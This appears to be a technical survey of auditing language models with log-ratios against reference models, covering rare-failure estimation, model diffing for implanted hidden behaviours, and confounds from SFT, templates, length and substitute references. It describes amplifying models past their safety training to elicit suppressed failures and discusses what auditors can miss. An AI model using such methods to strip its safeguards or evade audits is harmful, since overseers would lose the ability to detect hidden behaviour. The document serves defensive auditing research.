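If 2,000 samples contain no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.15 percent, or 1 in 670. At that rate, a model that answers millions of requests would fail thousands of times. Measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 by counting failures takes hundreds of thousands of samples, and a person or an automated grader has to judge each one.

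Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, estimate the rates of rare failures by blending two models. They mixed the logits of Qwen3-4B with those of a version modified to remove its tendency to refuse. As the mixture moved towards the original model, the logarithm of the compliance rate fell in roughly a straight line, provided the rate was below 50 percent. They measured the rate in mixtures where it was high enough to count, then extended the line to the original model. This distinguished prompts on which the model sometimes failed from those on which it never failed in 100,000 attempts, as well as direct sampling did with up to 30 times as many samples.

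In October 2026, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, reduced the labelling to a single batch. Their method runs amplification backwards, to undo safety training and then go further in the same direction:

$$\log p_\alpha(v\mid s)=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid s)-\alpha\log\frac{\pi(v\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid s)}+\text{constant}.$$

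Setting $\alpha=-1$ gives the finetuned model, and setting $\alpha=0$ gives the reference model. Positive values make the failures that training suppressed more common than they were before training.

The researchers first generate unlabelled samples at several strengths $\alpha$. Using the KL divergence from the reference model as a rough guide, they choose a strength $\alpha^*$ where failures are common but the line has not yet begun to bend. Then they draw 1,024 samples at $\alpha^*$ and label them. The share that fail gives the failure rate $P(\alpha^*)$.

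They also need the slope of the line, which the same batch provides. The failure rate is the total probability of all the responses that count as failures, a set we can call $H$. Differentiating its logarithm gives

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\log P(\alpha)=\sum_{y\in H}\frac{p_\alpha(y)}{P(\alpha)}\,\frac{d}{d\alpha}\log p_\alpha(y).$$

The fraction is the probability of response $y$ among failures, so the slope is the average, over the failures in the batch, of how fast each one's log-probability changes with $\alpha$. The token probabilities already computed for sampling are enough to work this out. If $m$ is the slope, the estimate for the finetuned model is

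$$P(-1)\approx P(\alpha^*)\,e^{-m(\alpha^*+1)}.$$

In one example, a model had to write code that compares two secret strings without leaking information through its running time. At $\alpha^*=4.5$, it failed in 124 of 1,024 samples. With an illustrative slope of 1.5, the finetuned model's failure rate would be $0.121\times e^{-8.25}$, or about 3 in 100,000. If the true slope were 10 percent lower, the rate would be about 7 in 100,000, so extrapolating this far makes the estimate very sensitive to small errors in the slope.

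Of the 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rates that Reichherzer and colleagues found by direct counting, which were as low as about 1 in 100,000. Each batch needed 1,024 labels, and the unlabelled samples brought the total to roughly 3,000 or 4,000 samples.

Importance sampling is an alternative that doesn't need a straight line. It draws samples from a model that fails often and weights each failure by how much less likely the target model is to produce it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used this method to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting.

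Either approach can go wrong when the two models fail in different ways. A reader of Pernice and Aranguri's post gave the example of a model that calls users a "numbskull" once in a million replies and a "buffoon" once in 100,000. If the less safe model only ever uses "numbskull", a line fitted to its insults predicts a rate of one in a million, about a tenth of the true rate. Reichherzer and colleagues found a similar problem on one coding task, where the amplified samples contained none of the failing programs that the finetuned model wrote. Importance sampling put the rate at about 1 percent of its true value. Extending the line gave 1.3 times the true value on that task, but an eighth of the true value on another task with little overlap.

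The evidence so far covers one 8-billion-parameter model and short pieces of code, with automatic checks for failure. Researchers must also define the failure before using the method. It can therefore follow up on a behaviour that Diff Mining or amplification has revealed, but it can't find an unknown one.

### Reading the outputs instead

An auditor could skip token probabilities and compare what the two models write. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, from February 2026, tests such a method. The method collects both models' responses to 1,000 real user prompts, has a language model describe how each pair differs, groups similar descriptions and summarises each group in a sentence. Another language model then checks these sentences against responses to 500 new prompts.

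For a model trained on risky financial advice, one of the sentences was that it "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful", which is much more informative than a list containing "stocks" and "invest" would be. The sentence applied to only 3.4 percent of the new prompts, about 17, but identified the right model every time. The method also showed that the finetuned model's responses had shrunk from an average of 496 tokens to 68, which a list of boosted tokens might not have made clear.

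In the same paper, the researchers tried a token-level method based on KL divergence. They looked for positions where the predictions of two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite differed most, then sampled continuations from each version. Most of the differences they found were in formatting, such as whether an equation had one dollar sign or two around it. Other token-level methods may have the same problem, although Diff Mining looks for tokens whose probability rises across many contexts, not for single positions where the models differ strongly.

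Methods that read a model's outputs can't detect a behaviour that doesn't appear in them. Both output-based methods in the paper missed that a version of Gemma had learned to assume its user was a woman. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were likely to elicit this assumption, and even on those, fewer than 7 percent of responses from either model made it. Token probabilities can shift without changing any sampled response, so comparing them might have revealed the assumption, but the paper does not report running its token-level method on this model.

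Minder and colleagues partly compared the two kinds of evidence. Their auditing agent identified the general subject of training for 91 percent of 33 test models when it had activation differences and five prompts per model. With 50 prompts and no activation differences, it identified the subject for 39 percent. The comparison is somewhat biased towards activation differences, because the output-based method uses 1,000 prompts, far more than 50. An auditor with access to token probabilities can use both kinds of evidence, and can use the boosted tokens to choose prompts.

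### Are the test models too easy?

Minder and colleagues showed that an auditor can infer a model's training objective from how it processes the first five tokens of an unrelated web page. They see this as a problem because such a model may be a poor stand-in for one with a real hidden objective.

They think the traces come from overfitting. When every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by raising the probability of cake-related text in every context. To test this, they replaced the part of the finetuned model's activations that carried the trace with the matching part of the reference model's activations. Predictions of the training documents got worse in all three models they examined. Predictions of ordinary web text improved in two of the three, as one would expect if the trace were a harmful side effect.

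Mixing in unrelated text removed most of the trace. Adding one part web text to ten parts training documents weakened it considerably, and with equal parts the agent no longer did well on any of the models. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace even without added text.

Diff Mining still worked better than activation differences when the training data was diluted enough that activation differences largely failed, which is evidence against this objection. But the evidence comes from one subject and one model with 1.7 billion parameters. Even at the highest dilution, a third of the training text was about cakes, whereas a real training set might contain a million examples with only a few hundred that teach something undesirable.

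The model with 52 false beliefs is more varied, but its beliefs all concern reward models, and many involve distinctive words such as "Kotlin". A tendency to flatter users or exploit loopholes in tests is not tied to particular words. How a model acquired a behaviour may also matter. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tested two methods on 56 models with 14 implanted behaviours. One, which compares the models' weights, did much better than earlier methods on models trained on synthetic documents, but hardly better than a baseline on models trained on conversation transcripts. The other, which amplifies logit differences, performed about as well overall.

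A more demanding test would train two models on the same full chat training set, but hide a few hundred examples of an undesirable behaviour in one model's copy. These examples would have no characteristic vocabulary. The auditor would receive both models, unlabelled, and the model from before chat training as the reference. Tokens boosted in both models would reflect the ordinary training, and only the remaining differences could point to the hidden examples.

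## What else moves the log-ratio besides the reward?

When the reference is the base model, the log-ratio reflects everything the model learned in later training, including the chat format, instruction following, a recognisable style and a tendency to write at length. Much of the total can come from imitating example responses, a training stage that uses no reward. An auditor can partly correct for each influence, but no single correction removes them all.

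### Splitting the log-ratio by stage

Suppose developers turn a base model $\pi_0$ into a final model $\pi_T$ through stages that produce $\pi_1$, $\pi_2$ and so on. For any response, the ratio of the final probability to the base probability is a product with one factor per stage:

$$\frac{\pi_T}{\pi_0}=\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0}\cdot\frac{\pi_2}{\pi_1}\cdots\frac{\pi_T}{\pi_{T-1}}.$$

Every intermediate model appears once above a line and once below one, so it cancels. Taking logarithms gives

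$$\log\frac{\pi_T}{\pi_0}=\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_{i-1}}.$$

This holds for any sequence of models, whatever the training was. The reward reading needs more. If stage $i$ maximised a reward $r_i$ with a KL penalty of strength $\beta_i$ against its own starting point $\pi_{i-1}$, and reached the optimum, its term equals $r_i/\beta_i-\log Z_i(x)$. A stage of SFT also contributes a term, but no reward stands behind it. For a model that went through SFT and then one round of preference training, the sum is

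$$\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{base}}}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}}{\pi_{\text{base}}}+\frac{r}{\beta}-\log Z(x).$$

The next table gives invented log-probabilities for a refusal and a harmful answer to the same request, and the change at each stage.

| | Base | SFT | Final | Change in SFT | Change in preference training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | −20 | −5 | −4 | +15 | +1 | +16 |
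| Harmful answer | −12 | −9 | −13 | +3 | −4 | −1 |
| Refusal minus harmful answer | −8 | +4 | +9 | +12 | +5 | +17 |

The two responses' log-ratios differ by 17 nats against the base model and 5 nats against the SFT model, so 12 of the 17 nats came from imitation. If $\beta$ was 0.1, the preference-training reward differed by 0.5 between them. Attributing all 17 nats to that reward would give a difference of 1.7.

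A large contribution from SFT can also hide damage done by preference training. Suppose preference training had left the refusal at −7 and the harmful answer at −8. The gap for that stage would be −3, so preference training would have made the refusal less likely relative to the harmful answer, as in the DPO experiment where Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost more than half of its refusals. The gap measured against the base model would still be +9.

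Using the SFT model as the reference removes the 12 nats, but developers often publish only the base model and the final one. Changing the reference also doesn't show what the 12 nats represent. SFT data often includes refusals, so the model may have learned to refuse by imitation. Those nats would then be a real effect of alignment training, though not of a reward. A final model may also have gone through more than one stage after SFT. Its log-ratio against the SFT model is then the sum of $r_1/\beta_1$, $r_2/\beta_2$ and so on, and the stage with the weakest penalty counts most.

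### Is the SFT part only style?

*Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the identity in which every training stage has a reward and all stages share one $\beta$. The log-ratio of a chat model to its base model then becomes a single total reward. This is convenient, but SFT had no reward to recover, so this is again the "as if" reading.

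Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Imprint*, give SFT a term of its own. They picture the SFT data as the result of filtering, in which developers keep texts that score well on a hidden quality $V$. Under that assumption, the SFT model's probabilities are the base model's multiplied by $e^{V}$ and rescaled. With $R$ for the reward in preference training, the log-ratio of the final model to the base model for a text $y$ is

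$$\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}=V(y)+\frac{R(y)}{\beta}-C,$$

where $C$ is a constant. They describe $V$ as the "style and format" that SFT teaches and $R$ as the values and preferences that come later.

The equation is sound, but it doesn't support those labels. Any SFT model fits the formula if $V$ is defined as its log-ratio against the base model, so $V$ covers everything SFT changed, including refusals. Preference training also affects style, because DPO can make answers much longer. Wu and colleagues derive the split but don't measure its two parts, which would be easy to measure in a model family with a public SFT checkpoint, such as OLMo 2.

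### The chat template

A chat model receives the user's message inside a template, a fixed arrangement of text and special tokens that marks where the message ends and the reply begins. Models usually learn the template during SFT. A base model may have seen few or no such markers, so its probabilities for the reply partly reflect the unfamiliar input.

Some of the template's effect cancels in the gap between two log-ratios. If the template makes every assistant-like reply 6 nats less likely under the base model, both log-ratios rise by 6 and the gap stays the same. But a missing assistant context may lower the probability of a refusal in an assistant's voice more than that of an answer that resembles a web page. Suppose the base model in the example above gets the request as plain text, with "Question:" and "Answer:" in place of the special tokens, and now assigns log-probabilities of −14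 to the refusal and −11 to the harmful answer. The gap against the base model falls from 17 to 12, although neither model has changed.

The marker that ends a reply can distort comparisons between log-ratios. If the base model gives it a probability of one in a million and the chat model gives it nearly 1, the marker adds 13.8 nats to the log-ratio of any complete response. This addition cancels when a complete refusal is compared with a complete harmful answer. In some collections of adversarial targets, however, the harmful answer is only an opening line with no end marker, so the gap between its log-ratio and that of a complete refusal is 13.8 nats too large.

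Giving both models the same tokens removes one source of difference. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, which compares five chat models with their base models. They use the chat model's tokenizer for both, so the prompts are byte-identical and only the weights differ.

Even when both models receive identical input, the log-ratio can depend on the prompt format, because the base model is unfamiliar with the chat template and the chat model is unfamiliar with plain-text prompts. An auditor can compute the log-ratio under two or three templates and treat the spread as uncertainty. An SFT reference largely avoids the problem because it has already learned the template.

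### Learning to go along with the prompt

SFT also changes how strongly a model responds to what the user writes, and this can look like a change in values. Gupta and colleagues studied the effect with multiple-choice questions that contained a misleading cue. In one version, the user mentioned believing a certain wrong answer. In others, the prompt contained an irrelevant argument, worked examples with wrong answers, or a fake earlier reply from the model. They counted a "flip" when a model answered correctly without the cue but gave the suggested wrong answer with it.

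Across the published checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, the flip rate rose from 5.3 percent in the base model to 57.7 percent after SFT, the largest change between any two stages. A simple linear test on the model's internal activations predicted whether it would flip with an average AUROC of 0.755 after SFT, close to the 0.759 in the final model.

This is evidence that imitation, rather than a preference reward, can be the main source of an unwanted tendency. If an auditor used the base model as the reference and found a negative gap on prompts with such cues, the SFT data would be the first place to look. However, the stage-by-stage result comes from one line of models and is based on behaviour and activations, not log-ratios. Behaviour and log-ratios can change by different amounts. A shift in log-odds from +0.5 to −0.5 changes the answer, but a later shift from −0.5 to −8 does not, even though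 it is far larger in nats. Gupta and colleagues read each model's answers from the probabilities of the answer letters, so computing the gap for each stage would take little more than a subtraction.

The other families had only a base model and a chat model. In Llama, Gemma and Mistral, the base model flipped less than 2 percent as often as the chat model. Qwen2.5-7B was the exception, with about 5,600 flips in the base model and 3,700 in the chat model. Gupta and colleagues point to a possible reason in Qwen's technical report, which describes using earlier chat models to filter the pretraining data and write some of it. This base model has therefore already learned from the output of aligned models. The reference would then already include part of what SFT teaches in other families, and the log-ratio would understate that part.

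### Recognising machine-written text

The clearest evidence that the log-ratio reflects more than values comes from research on detecting machine-written text. Two detection methods score a text by the log-ratio of its probability under a chat model to its probability under the base model. A high score suggests that a machine wrote the text. Neither method measures whether the text is safe, honest or helpful.

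Liu and colleagues leave the prompt empty, so the prompt constant is the same for every text and doesn't affect the ranking. They tested the log-ratio on DetectRL, a benchmark of human and machine writing from several fields. With the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models, its average of AUROC and F1 (a measure of classification accuracy) was 91.8, compared with 77.5 for the chat model's log-likelihood alone. With the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models, the log-ratio scored only 77.1, about the same as the best alternative.

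Using Llama-2-7B and its chat version, Wu and colleagues found that the raw log-ratio had an average AUROC of 85.6 percent across four benchmarks, close to the 86.1 percent of the strongest earlier detector they tested. Their improved score, LAPD, reached 92.4 percent. It weights each token's log-ratio by how unlikely the token is under the chat model, then standardises the total against the score expected for tokens drawn from the base model at the same positions.

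Their test on news texts shows how much the division by the reference contributes:

| Score | AUROC on news texts |
|---|---|
| Log-likelihood, base model | 69.6% |
| Log-likelihood, chat model | 70.0% |
| Log-ratio of the two | 96.6% |
| LAPD | 99.4% |

A text's probability depends heavily on its subject. For example, a simple sentence written by a human can be more predictable than a technical paragraph written by a machine. Both models assign the technical paragraph a lower probability, so taking the ratio cancels most of the subject's effect and leaves mainly the difference between the two models.

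That change can't be specific to Llama, because in this test the log-ratio of two Llama 2 models separated human writing from texts written by GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The simplest explanation is that chat models from different developers share a style, and that training moved Llama towards it.

A preference reward might also explain the result, if developers reward similar qualities and machine-written texts have more of them. A comparison by Liu and colleagues counts against this. On the part of the benchmark that spans several fields, two explicit reward models trained to judge preferences had AUROCs of 45 and 51 percent, roughly chance, and a third reached 73 percent. The log-ratio of the Llama 3.2 models reached 98 percent on the same texts, so it contains a strong signal that these rewards mostly lack. The comparison isn't conclusive, because such reward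 models are designed to score answers to prompts and may work badly on a text without a prompt.

Polishing shows the effect of style more directly. When a language model polished the human-written texts in the benchmark, the AUROC was 85 percent, compared with 94 to 96 percent after automatic paraphrase or translation into another language and back. The polished texts still had human authors and much the same content, but Liu and colleagues suggest that they scored higher because their prose was smoother.

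The Qwen2.5 models gave the weakest detection of the families Liu and colleagues tried, with scores of 70 and 73. This could be because the Qwen2.5 base models already write somewhat like chat models, but neither study tests that explanation.

Comparing a response written by a chat model with one written by a person can mislead an auditor. If machine style adds 0.1 nats per token to the log-ratio, a harmful answer of 200 tokens gains 20 nats merely because a chat model wrote it. A hand-written refusal doesn't get this increase, so the gap between the refusal's log-ratio and the harmful answer's may turn negative without any failure of alignment. Taking both responses from the same source reduces this problem.

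### Long responses

The log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so a small but consistent difference per token grows with length. If training raised the log-probability of typical assistant prose by 0.05 nats per token, a 10-token refusal would have a log-ratio of +0.5 and a 400-token harmful answer would have one of +20. The refusal's log-ratio would be 19.5 nats lower only because the refusal is shorter.

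Large length effects also appear in real models. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) sampled several responses per prompt from a DPO-trained model and ranked them by log-ratio. The top response was on average 1,031 characters longer than the bottom one. Subtracting a small per-character penalty, tuned for this purpose, brought the average difference to −21 characters.

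Length also affects the log-ratio on reasoning problems. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LaSeR* that the log-ratio's absolute value grows in proportion to the length of the response. They consider it an unreliable guide to correctness because incorrect solutions are usually longer than correct ones. Similarly, in text detection, Liu and colleagues found that the best threshold for separating human from machine writing shifted roughly in proportion to the length of the text.

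Length can distort training as well as measurement, because DPO's loss contains the same sums. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, built two training sets of 27,000 pairs each from UltraFeedback. The preferred response was always longer in one set and always shorter in the other. They trained a 13-billion-parameter SFT model on each set with DPO, then repeated the training with a modified loss that sums over an equal number of randomly drawn tokens from each response.

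| Training pairs | Average on five benchmarks, DPO | Same, with equal numbers of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response longer | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Preferred response shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 |

The SFT model scored 49.7 before this training. The two sets may differ in content, but both columns use the same pairs, so the drop to 40.6 must have depended on how the loss handles length.

With the full dataset, DPO lengthened this model's answers from 262 to 372 tokens on average. Answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had several kinds of preference training, stayed at about 420 tokens. The length bias is therefore common but not inevitable. It also arises in the preference stage, so using an SFT model as the reference doesn't remove it.

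### Averages and matched pairs

One way to handle length is to divide each log-ratio by the number of tokens. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, describes DPO training with this average because a gap between summed log-ratios partly reflects length rather than quality. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) uses a similar average for measurement. It subtracts the average log-probability per token of an aligned response from that of a misaligned one, then calculates how much this difference changes from the base model. The result is the reward gap per token with its sign reversed. The paper cautions that this "does not directly estimate generated misalignment", and its researchers sample and judge responses separately.

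The reward equation holds for the sum, so the average no longer equals the reward even when training meets every condition. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) reports that averaging during training significantly lowered its own method's scores on two chat benchmarks. Lu and colleagues also tried averaging, with a correction for scale. It produced shorter answers than their sampling method but had a lower length-adjusted win rate, 14.5 percent against 17.6.

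Averaging the log-ratio over tokens can also introduce a length effect. Safety training changes the first few tokens most. Suppose it lowers the log-probability of the first two tokens of a harmful answer by 8 nats in total and leaves the rest unchanged. The sum is −8 nats whether the answer has 20 tokens or 400, but the average is −0.4 nats per token for the shorter answer and −0.02 for the longer one. The sum describes this kind of change better, while the average is better for a steady drift in style. When the sum and the average give opposite signs for a gap between answers, a plot of the token-level log-ratios can show which case applies.

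When the two responses in a pair have equal length, the sum and the average give the gap the same sign, so the choice between them doesn't affect which response scores higher. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, matched pairs of sound and harmful advice for both length and hedging. They had a model write the two responses in separate passes, since a model that writes both at once might add contrasts in style.

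Matching lengths is harder for refusals, because they are naturally short while harmful answers are often long. The auditor has to lengthen the refusal or shorten the answer. Either may produce text that the model would hardly ever write, which is a problem because the log-ratio is sensitive to wording.

Other features that tend to accompany length may still differ. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution* that training can increase such features instead of length. When they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning with a length penalty, its answers became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open factual questions correctly. Without the penalty, its confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels.

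They also prove that an evaluator who scores a fixed set of responses can't tell whether a bias has gone or has moved to another feature, even if the evaluator knows the true reward. Their proof concerns corrections to a reward before training, but an auditor faces a similar limit, because a gap on matched pairs can't rule out a length bias in the responses the aligned model writes itself. Lamparth and colleagues recommend sampling from the trained model and tracking several features at once, such as length, confidence and sycophancy.

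### A harmless finetune as a control

Matching can deal only with influences the auditor has thought of. The auditor can account for some of the others with a control finetune, which trains a second copy of the starting model with the same method, template and number of steps, but on data unrelated to the behaviour in question. Changes that appear in both copies are probably side effects of finetuning.

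Puri and Prakash ran such a control on explicit reward models. They trained one on 1,000 pairs of medical advice with the harmful response marked as better, and another on financial advice marked the same way. They trained the control on 1,000 medical pairs in which both responses were sound and the more polite one was marked as better. They tested all versions on 799 new pairs from eight fields. The margin in the table is the harmful response's score minus the sound one's, for the reward model based on Llama.

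| Training | Pairs with the harmful response scored higher | Average margin | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | −37.1 | – |
| Politeness (control) | 9.5% | −3.0 | +34.1 |
| Harmful medical advice | 87.6% | +2.6 | +39.7 |
| Harmful financial advice | 97.6% | +3.6 | +40.6 |

The politeness training, used as a control, produced more than four-fifths as much shift as the harmful training, so it looks almost as bad if judged by the shift alone. Yet the control model still ranked over 90 percent of pairs correctly. Most of the shift came from a general shrinking of the scores, which occurred as the angle between the model's internal representations of sound and harmful responses narrowed. That angle fell from about 28 degrees to about 4 after both harmful and harmless training. Without the control, a researcher might have mistaken the narrowing for a sign of harmful content.

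These scores come from an output layer and are not log-ratios, which might not shift as much. In the same study, the researchers also trained ordinary language models on the harmful pairs and scored them by average log-probability, but the main comparison has no politeness control for those models. The results still show why a shift in probabilities needs to be checked against behaviour. DPO raised the share of pairs on which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct favoured the harmful response from 25 percent to between 67 and 71 percent, but none of 800 sampled answers to open questions was misaligned. SFT raised the share less, to between 54 and 56 percent, but produced misaligned answers 1.2 to 8 percent of the time.

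For the log-ratio, subtracting a control has a simple meaning. Write $L$ for a model's log-odds between the better and the worse response. Both reward gaps subtract the same $L_{\text{ref}}$, so

$$\Delta_{\text{aligned}}-\Delta_{\text{control}}=L_{\text{aligned}}-L_{\text{control}}.$$

Subtracting the control's log-ratio from the aligned model's cancels the original reference and leaves the log-ratio of the aligned model to the control. In the earlier example, the base model gives the refusal a log-probability of −20 and the harmful answer −12. Suppose the auditor finetunes the base model on ordinary conversations about cooking and programming, and the refusal rises to −12 and the harmful answer to −10. The refusal has gained 6 nats more than the harmful answer, so about half of the 12-nat gap from SFT would have appeared without any refusals in the data. The other 6 nats are a better estimate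 of the effect of the safety examples.

The difference between the aligned model and the control no longer equals a reward, because no training stage penalised distance from the control. Its size also depends on what the auditor puts in the harmless data. Even the politeness data raised the share of wrongly ranked pairs from 0 to 9.5 percent, and to 22 percent on medical advice. Several controls with different harmless subjects would give a range instead of a single number. Each one requires access to the starting weights and a training run, which takes far more compute than calculating the log-ratio.

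## What happens when the reference is not the model's own starting point?

With any other reference, the log-ratio measures the whole difference between the two models, and alignment training may account for only a small part of it. The rest comes from differences in data, size and architecture, and can be large enough to reverse the sign of a reward gap.

### How the true reference goes missing

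Developers often don't publish the model's starting point. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares chat models with their base models, except for Microsoft's Phi-4, whose developers kept the base model private over safety concerns.

Sometimes the right reference model is public but easy to confuse with another. InternLM2 includes two pretrained models with 7 billion parameters. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of how training after pretraining affects cooperation, uses the one listed as the parent in the SFT model's documentation. The other had additional pretraining, so a log-ratio against it would subtract the effect of training that the SFT model never received.

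A distilled model has its own starting point, but much of its behaviour comes from the teacher model it learned to imitate. If the reference is the starting point, the log-ratio includes whatever knowledge the teacher passed on. Using the teacher as the reference instead mostly shows where the imitation fell short.

Researchers may also choose a substitute reference model for convenience, as Xie and colleagues did with TinyLlama, or compare models from two unrelated families to see how they differ.

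### The added term

Write $\pi_{\text{sub}}$ for the substitute. For any response,

$$\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{sub}}}=\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}+\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_{\text{sub}}}.$$

The first term on the right is the log-ratio the auditor wants. The second contains every difference between the true reference and the substitute. The algebra is the same as for training stages, but here the extra term need not come from the aligned model's own training.

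Suppose the aligned model is large and the substitute is small. The harmful answer is 100 tokens of technical instructions, which the larger model predicts better by 0.1 nats per token. The table gives invented log-probabilities and the resulting log-ratios.

| | Substitute | True reference | Aligned model | Log-ratio, true reference | Log-ratio, substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | −9 | −9 | −6 | +3 | +3 |
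| Harmful answer | −110 | −100 | −102 | −2 | +8 |
| Reward gap | | | | +5 | −5 |

Training made the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely, as the developers wanted. An auditor using the substitute as the reference would still record a failure, because the larger model knows more chemistry.

Averaging over many prompts would not remove this error, because a small substitute reference model lowers the gap on every prompt where the harmful answer requires specialist knowledge. Those may be the prompts that matter most.

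The added term cancels when an auditor compares two finetuned versions of one model on the same pair of responses, using the same substitute reference for both. The difference between their gaps is then the same as with the true reference.

### Two references for the same model

The maths experiments in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) give some idea of how much the reference matters in practice. The teacher was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reinforcement learning had improved from 28.5 to 51.3 percent on AIME 2024, and the student was a 7-billion-parameter model that already scored 56.7 percent.

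In ordinary on-policy distillation, the student writes solutions and training moves its token probabilities towards the teacher's. The signal for each token is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, so the student acts as the reference. This method lowered the student's score to about 50 percent, because the student picked up the small teacher's limitations along with its skills. Feng and colleagues then replaced the student's probability in the ratio with that of the teacher's checkpoint from before reinforcement learning, and the student's score rose to 63.1 percent. The second method also penalises the student for moving away from its starting point, so the change of reference may not explain the whole difference.

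Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, compared two reference models and kept the rest of the training the same. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student towards the log-probabilities of a 4-billion-parameter teacher, plus a quarter of the teacher's log-ratio to the reference. When the reference is the student's starting model, the log-ratio includes the difference in knowledge between a smaller and a larger model, so they expected it to be noisier. Using the teacher from before its reinforcement learning as the reference instead improved the results on both maths and code.

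Yang and colleagues could not obtain the earlier version of a 30-billion-parameter teacher, so they used the student's starting model as the reference instead. A 4-billion-parameter student trained this way still averaged 45.3 percent in maths, compared with 42.6 percent for plain imitation. But a training signal can help on average even if it is wrong for many tokens. An auditor who reads the sign of a single gap needs that sign to be right for that prompt.

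### Replacing an unpublished base model

One option is to recreate the base model. VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base* describes an attempt to train an aligned model back into one that continues text. The result shares the aligned model's architecture, but a log-ratio against it also includes the effects of the retraining. Without the original base model, outsiders can't check how closely the recreated one matches it.

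Another option is an older model, trained before chatbot text became common on the web. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) describes OpenAI's davinci-002 as relatively "clean", whereas newer base models such as Llama and Mistral may have learned from other models' outputs. Using davinci-002 as the reference for a recent model would avoid that problem, but the log-ratio would also reflect every other difference between the two models.

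An auditor can estimate beforehand how much error a substitute reference introduces by testing a model family whose true reference is public. The auditor would compute the gaps twice, once with the true reference and once with the kind of substitute they plan to use, and count how often the sign changes. None of the studies here reports such a count for safety prompts.

### Llama as a finetuned Gemma

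The most detailed comparison of two model families by log-ratio grew out of work on explicit reward models. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the "greatest thing ever" question, about 256,000 tokens for models built on Gemma and 128,000 for those built on Llama 3. Two of the models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preferences, but the one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", while the one built on Llama favoured "Freedom".

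Christian and colleagues (2026) traced this difference to the underlying language models. They treated the log-ratio of a Llama chat model to a Gemma chat model as an implicit reward, the one that would turn Gemma into Llama if Gemma were trained on it.

To keep out junk tokens, they weighted each log-ratio by the token's average probability. With $p$ for Gemma's probability and $q$ for Llama's, the resulting mixture-weighted log-ratio is

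$$\text{MWLR}=\tfrac12\,(p+q)\,(\log q-\log p).$$

These invented values show what the weighting does:

| Token | Gemma, $p$ | Llama, $q$ | Log-ratio | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.10 | 0.50 | +1.61 | +0.48 |
| Uncommon | 0.0001 | 0.01 | +4.61 | +0.023 |
| Junk | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁷ | +6.91 | +0.0000003 |

The raw log-ratio puts the junk token first and the common one last, and the weighting reverses the order. The weighted order suits a search for the most visible differences better than a search for rare failures. The uncommon token is a hundred times as likely under Llama, but its weighted score is about a twentieth of the common token's. If it were the opening word of a harmful reply, an auditor would want it much higher on the list.

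### A test with ten words

Christian and colleagues tested the score on the Gemma model they had finetuned to favour ten authority-related words, such as "obedience" and "duty". They trained it on 360 pairs, each combining one of these words with a question about the best thing in the world, and repeated each pair 50 times. On nine prompts held back from training, the model always answered with one of the ten words.

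They then compared eight ways of scoring the difference between this model and the original, including the raw log-ratio, versions that capped very low log-probabilities, and versions with other weights. Four of the eight put all ten words in the top ten when the test prompts used the same chat template as the training data. Without the matching template, the mixture-weighted score tied for best with a score weighted by the finetuned model's probability alone. They preferred the mixture because swapping the two models just reverses its ranking, while swapping them under the other score can produce a different ranking.

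The test was easy because the finetuning had changed nearly every answer. It also used the true reference, since the authority-loving model had been trained from the original Gemma. It therefore provides little evidence about what the score means for two models trained separately.

### "Freedom", "Love" and two asterisks

For Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, the highest-scoring token was "Freedom", at +0.50. "Love" had the second-lowest score of 85,517 tokens, at −0.39. The lowest score, −0.51, was for a pair of asterisks, which starts bold text in Markdown, so the most extreme difference between the two models in this example was in formatting.

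Formatting doesn't explain the result for "Love", though. When Christian and colleagues replaced the small Gemma model with larger ones, the score for the asterisks shrank to −0.007 and then −0.0009, while the score for "Love" moved further from zero, to −0.62 and −0.64.

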